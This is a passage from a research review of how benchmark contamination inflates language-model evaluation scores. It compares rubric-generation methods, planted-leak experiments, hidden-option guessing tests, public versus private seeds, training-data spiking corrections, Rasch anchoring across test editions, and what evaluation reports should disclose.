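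The gap is probably smaller on ordinary answers, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept pairs in which the worse answer looked better, for example by being longer or neatly formatted. A similar gap could still appear in tests of honesty or sycophancy, where the worse reply is often the more pleasing one.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, argue that generated rubrics fail because they describe good answers in general instead of picking out what separates two similar ones. Their method, SVR, starts from pairs with a known preference and asks a model which criterion would tell them apart. It collects the criteria in a bank of about 1,000 and scores a pair as

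F = Σ α_i w_i z_i

Here z_i measures how strongly criterion i favours the first answer, w_i is the criterion's general importance, and α_i is its relevance to the prompt. Training adjusts α and w so that F is positive when the first answer is preferred. The method then finds pairs it still gets wrong or barely gets right, has a model write tempting but flawed answers to the same prompts, and derives new criteria from both. For a new prompt, it selects six criteria before it is given any answers.

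On RubricBench, the same judge reached 59.0% with its own rubrics, 82.8% with SVR and 83.1% with human rubrics. Most of the remaining difference was in safety, where SVR scored 83.8% and human rubrics 92.5%.

SVR's result may be partly due to exposure. Its training pairs came from HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences that is also one of the sources of RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared a run of 13 words with the test sets, but such filters miss nearly all semantic duplicates. Even with no duplicates left, learning from the same collection is distribution-level exposure. Two other results in the paper fit this explanation. Giving the six selected criteria equal weights cut accuracy to 64.3%, so much of the gain depends on weights fitted to HelpSteer3. Across three broader benchmarks, SVR averaged 87.2%, compared with 87.0% for the same judge without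 a rubric, though those tests left less room for improvement. A better test would use human rubrics for pairs from an unrelated source.

Methods that do not learn from human preferences remain far behind. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) drafts five rubrics per prompt and tests each criterion on answers from a strong and a weak model. It keeps the draft that best separates the two models, adds criteria for faults that draft missed, and removes any criteria that the weak model passes clearly more often than the strong one. It scored 59.8% on RubricBench, counting only pairs with clearly different scores. On four other benchmarks, its rankings of answers correlated with those from expert rubrics at 0.43 on average. GPT-5.1 wrote the rubrics and supplied the strong answers, so a criterion could survive because it matched GPT-5.1's style. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that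 experts always review the generated rubrics.

Rubrics are also useful for training, which creates another route for exposure. When Tkachenko and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model for satisfying generated rubrics on 1,204 health prompts, its score on 500 unseen prompts, graded on doctors' criteria, rose by 20.5% relative to its starting score. The model may well have learned to give better health advice, but a developer who trains against the kind of rubric a test uses can raise a model's score on every new edition of the test, even if the prompts are new.

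## Measuring how much contamination remains

New prompts, private items and fresh seeds each block some leaks, but we can't determine from the design alone how much score inflation remains. Apartsin and Aperstein call CoEval's resistance "a structural property of generation, not a post-hoc filter", while PARAMETR-Bench's developer treats resistance as a hypothesis until an experiment has tested it. The second approach is safer because contamination can go unnoticed. Soofi S's developers watched its scores throughout training and noticed nothing odd while the model learned from paraphrased GPQA questions.

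CoEval's search for 13-word overlaps found none, but such searches miss nearly all semantic duplicates. Measuring inflation requires comparing scores.

### Planting a leak

Apartsin and Aperstein deliberately contaminated Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, by fine-tuning it until it had memorised 200 questions from SciQ, a public set of science questions. They then tested it on those questions and on 100 new ones that required the same ability. For comparison, they tested the original model and the much stronger GPT-4o-mini.

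| Model | 200 SciQ questions | 100 fresh questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, untouched | 0.625 | 0.53 | 0.095 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained on the 200 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.81 | 0.035 |

On the leaked questions, the tiny model beat GPT-4o-mini. On the fresh ones it lost.

The gap of 0.26 overstates the effect of memorisation, because the 200 questions may simply have been easier. The untouched copy also did better on them, by about 0.10, without any extra training. Subtracting its gap leaves about 0.16 for memorisation:

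(1.00 − 0.74) − (0.625 − 0.53) ≈ 0.16

Nobody could have separated the two causes without the untouched copy. If the fresh questions had been the easier ones, the difference in difficulty would have hidden part of the leak.

Training raised accuracy by 0.375 on the leaked questions and by 0.21 on questions the model had never seen. More than half of the gain on the leaked questions therefore came from practice with this kind of question (distribution-level exposure), and testing on fresh questions does not remove that effect.

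The 0.16 is also imprecise. With 100 fresh questions, its standard error is roughly 0.05 to 0.07, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.31. The estimate also depends on the choice of clean model, and subtracting GPT-4o-mini's gap would have given 0.225. Apartsin and Aperstein assume that current models have trained on SciQ, so the untouched copy may not be clean.

How evaluators make the fresh questions determines what the gap includes. *CleanScore* (2026) discusses GSM1k, a set of newly written problems that match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some model families scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while others scored about the same on both. The drop can come from memorising GSM8K problems, but also from relying on its typical phrasing, problem types and number sizes.

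Outsiders rarely have a clean copy of the model they want to test. As a substitute, *Excess Separability* (2026) proposes ranking questions by how familiar they look in the model's internal activations, then comparing accuracy on the most and least familiar quarters. Easy questions are often short and formulaic, and more likely to recur online, so even without a leak they would look familiar and raise accuracy in the most familiar quarter. To correct for this, the method estimates each question's difficulty from a panel of older or verifiably clean models and resamples the two quarters until they are equally hard.

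A planted leak shows how one model responds to one kind of exposure. Real leaks are usually lighter than one in which a model learns 200 questions perfectly, and many involve reworded items. The design can be adapted to other evaluations, such as a sycophancy test. Researchers could fine-tune a copy of a model on published Bloom conversations with careful replies added, then compare it with the original on the same scenarios and on new ones. This would provide evidence about leaks, which Bloom's tests with planted quirks did not provide.

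### Guessing a hidden answer option

The guessing test that Sun and colleagues used to screen their models is another check, and it needs no retraining. It hides one of a question's wrong options and asks the model to supply it, which in theory only a model that has seen the question can do. Sun and colleagues showed the model all the other options. Islam and colleagues showed only those before the hidden one, and they used only questions with very short, numerical or mathematical options so that requiring an exact match was fair. The score is the share of hidden options the model gets exactly right. In an earlier study, GPT-4 scored 57% on MMLU.

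Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly guessed far fewer options in FLAME's benchmarks than in three older ones. FLAME's questions were new, so no model could have memorised them. The result is therefore more useful as a measure of how often models guess correctly without having seen the question than as support for Islam and colleagues' conclusion that generating new questions makes a test robust to contamination. The rate of correct guesses was low but not zero, and Islam and colleagues suspect that patterns in the options explain it.

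Their instructions to the writer model contain two such patterns. The fifth option is always "None of the above". Unless the researchers left it out, it would have been the hidden option in up to a quarter of cases, and a model that sees the other four can easily guess it. The wrong options must also reflect realistic mistakes. For the baker problem, these would include 84, from forgetting to subtract the rolls sold, and 143, from adding them. A capable model can work out both. Gemini had an additional advantage because it wrote the options.

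The guessing rate can therefore rise with a model's ability as well as with contamination, and benchmarks with different styles of option are hard to compare. Comparing models trained before and after a benchmark's publication would be better, as would writing new questions with options in the same style. Even a convincing result shows only that a model has seen the questions, not how many points it gained from them. A low rate doesn't rule out semantic duplicates, since the version of the library problem on a homework forum has different wrong options or none.

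Free-form prompts have no answer options to hide, so an evaluator could instead hide an arbitrary detail of a published scenario, such as what a character's dog warned her about, and use unpublished scenarios as the baseline.

### Public seeds against private seeds

When a program generates the test, evaluators can draw two sets of items from the same generator and leak only one. PARAMETR-Bench has begun such an experiment. Its developer published four seeds, along with the images, tables and answers they produce, to maximize the chance that web crawlers would collect them, and kept another four seeds private. A later model trained on the published material should do better on the public seeds than on the private ones. The first runs date from May 2026, and the developer expected an informative result to take about a year.

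Whether the experiment can detect a leak depends on the number of independent items. If a model has accuracy p on each of two sets of n items, the standard error of the difference is

√(2p(1 − p) / n)

With 500 items per set and 60% accuracy, the standard error of the difference in accuracy between two sets is about 3.1 points. A difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 95% level, so gaps under about 6 points can't be distinguished from chance. A test of this size would miss a real effect of 6 points about half the time, and an effect would have to be nearly 9 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

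PARAMETR-Bench's judge marks about 1,900 criteria per run, but they come from only 16 task instances, four tasks with four seeds each. Criteria within an instance are not independent, because a model that misreads an image early in an analysis will fail many of the later criteria as well. The formula for near-identical Bloom scenarios also applies here, with about 119 criteria per instance. The table assumes 60% accuracy.

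| Correlation between criteria in one instance | Equivalent independent criteria per set | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,900 | 3 points |
| 0.05 | 276 | 8 points |
| 0.2 | 77 | 15 points |
| 1 | 16 | 34 points |

Both sets use the same four tasks, so comparing them task by task would remove some of this noise, but not the differences between seeds, which were large on some tasks. Adding seeds would help far more than adding criteria, though each added seed requires more model calls.

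The absence of a gap is evidence that the design survives direct exposure, but only if the model trained on the published files, and trained on them enough to matter. In the MATH experiment, ten copies or fewer hardly changed accuracy. A canary string in the files would help establish whether a model had seen them. The comparison also cannot detect practice on the generator, because that practice helps equally on both sets.

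### Spiking the training data

Developers can do more than outsiders because they control the training data. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers deliberately add randomly chosen test items to it, each in a known number of copies. The added items then differ from the held-back ones only by chance and exposure. By comparing the two groups, developers can learn what a memorised item looks like in their model and use that to correct scores when nobody knows which items leaked.

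The correction uses two estimates for each test item i. The first, c_i, is the probability that the item leaked. It comes from how probable the model finds the item's text, and a curve with two adjustable parameters, fitted to the planted items, converts this into a probability. The other estimate, q_i, is the probability that the model would have answered correctly without the leak. For this, the researchers used another language model's confidence in the right answer as a measure of difficulty. With y_i as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, they compared four ways to estimate the clean score:

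- Naive: Σ y_i / n
- Weighting: Σ (1 − c_i) y_i / Σ (1 − c_i)
- Imputation: Σ q_i / n
- Combined: Σ [c_i q_i + (1 − c_i) y_i] / n

Suppose a model correctly answers a question that has a 90% probability of having leaked, and that without the leak it would have had a 40% chance of answering correctly. The naive method counts the answer as 1. Weighting nearly excludes it, imputation counts it as 0.4, and the combined method counts it as 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46.

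To find out which method works best, Wei and colleagues used pairs of Hubble models. Both models in a pair have 8 billion parameters and were trained on the same 500 billion tokens, but one was also trained on test items from five benchmarks, with 1 to 256 copies of each. The clean model's score serves as the true score. The researchers set aside about 4,000 items for fitting the estimates and drew 1,000 simulated tests from the rest, each with 500 questions, 30% of them leaked. This table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error on MMLU, in points. In the last three columns, the leaked questions had 64 or 256 copies and were all easy, all medium or all hard for the clean model.

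| Method | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies | Easy items leaked | Medium items leaked | Hard items leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 29.2 |
| Older method without spiking | 7.4 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 14.8 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Weighting | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 4.1 | 22.3 |
| Imputation | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| Combined | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 15.4 |

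When heavily copied items leaked at random, the combined method cut the error from 13.1 points to 1.8. Items copied only once were nearly undetectable. The best detector ranked a leaked MMLU item above a clean one only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But these items also did little harm, so leaving the score uncorrected worked about as well as correcting it.

The accuracy of a corrected score depends heavily on which items leaked. If hard items leaked, discounting them leaves an easier test, and weighting is still off by 22.3 points. If easy items leaked, the model would have answered most of them correctly anyway, so the raw score is almost right and the combined method introduces an error of 11.2 points. A developer with a real model won't know which case applies and should publish the raw score next to the corrected one.

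Wei and colleagues criticise the older method as inconsistent. That method automatically sets a suspicion threshold and drops the items above it. It did badly with single copies and easy items, but on MMLU it beat spiking with simple weighting in the other four settings. The main evidence for spiking therefore comes from the combined method.

With spiking, ten planted items were enough to fit the curve used to estimate which items leaked. Imputation also relies on estimates of correctness, and these needed several hundred clean items before imputation did as well as weighting. The planted texts need not come from the test. When MMLU items were heavily copied, weighting with a detector fitted on Wikipedia passages reduced the error from 13.1 points to 5.5, compared with 4.7 for a detector fitted on MMLU itself. With 16 copies, however, weighting with the Wikipedia detector was slightly worse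 than no correction.

The Hubble models contain only exact duplicates, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. A semantic duplicate can teach a model the solution without making the test's own wording more probable, so these detectors would probably miss it. The simulation also leaves out any improvement on other questions from training on leaked items, because Wei and colleagues regard this as generalisation that needs no correction. In the SciQ experiment, that improvement was larger than the effect of memorisation.

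The estimated probabilities also depend on how common leaks were among the planted items. A curve fitted on a set in which half the items leaked will flag too many clean items on a test in which only one in a hundred leaked. The approach also requires the developer's cooperation. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers release the planted data so that outside auditors can use it too.

### Comparing one edition with the next

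Replacing a test's items removes old leaks but also changes its difficulty. Evaluators can correct for this with a reference model whose weights never change. If it scored 70% on the spring edition and 62% on the autumn edition, the autumn questions must be harder for it, because the model is the same. Evaluators can then use that 8-point drop to estimate what a new model that scores 80% in autumn would have scored in spring.

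The Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, describes the probability P of a correct answer by

ln(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty

The reference model's value on this scale fell from 0.85 to 0.49, so the autumn edition is harder by 0.36. Adding this difference to the new model's 1.39 gives 1.74 (using unrounded values), which corresponds to a spring score of about 85%. The calculation assumes that all questions in an edition are equally difficult. With 500 questions per edition, the 0.36 has a margin of error of about 0.26, so using several reference models is safer than using one.

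Test designers use the term "anchor" for what two editions of a test have in common. As *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains, this can be a set of shared questions or a group of shared test-takers, and language models make convenient test-takers because they can answer every question. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses both. Its pipeline uses a panel of reference models to set the difficulty of the anchor questions, then places newly generated questions on the same scale. The scale becomes unreliable for a model much stronger than the panel because few anchor questions are near the limit of that model's ability. When this happens, the method generates harder ones.

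Reusing anchor questions exposes them, so newer models may have trained on them. If so, those models will do better on the anchors than on the new questions, the new edition will look harder than it is, and the adjustment will raise their scores. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes a partial remedy from educational testing, which is to align the two editions provisionally, remove the worst-fitting tenth of the anchors, and repeat this up to five times. This should catch leaked anchors if there are only a few, but if most have leaked, the alignment will fit the leaked ones.

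Reference models with fixed weights cannot learn from later leaks, so they are the better anchor for most generated tests. The evaluator has to keep a copy of these models, so they must have open weights. For open-ended answers, the same judge also has to score both editions.

### What a report should disclose

According to Angulo and colleagues, a score depends on at least five things: the model, the testing software, the effort spent getting good answers from the model, the range of items sampled and the state of contamination. Published results usually give the model and the score. Official guidance covers only part of this. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover how to design new evaluations or interpret results. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), sets out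 general principles because companies, governments and independent researchers currently follow different norms.

For a pipeline that generates its own items, readers need at least:

- the version of the generator's code, its difficulty settings and its random seeds, or the configuration file if a language model wrote the items
- the exact versions of the writer, target and judge models, with the judge's instructions
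- the dates on which the evaluator generated the items and ran the test, and the date on which each target model's training data end
- which items, answers and seeds are public, and which companies received the private ones during testing
- the result of every leak check, including those that found nothing, with the number of independent items behind it

The last item is the most likely to be missing. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for AI evaluation adds that common analyses can misjudge uncertainty even when they report it. A statement that public and private scores "did not differ" is weak evidence that they match if the test could not have detected a gap smaller than 15 points.

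Publishing the seeds of a test still in use would reveal its questions. An evaluator can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the seeds combined with a long random string on the day of the test, then reveal the seeds and the string when retiring the test. Anyone can then check that the evaluator did not choose the seeds after seeing the scores.
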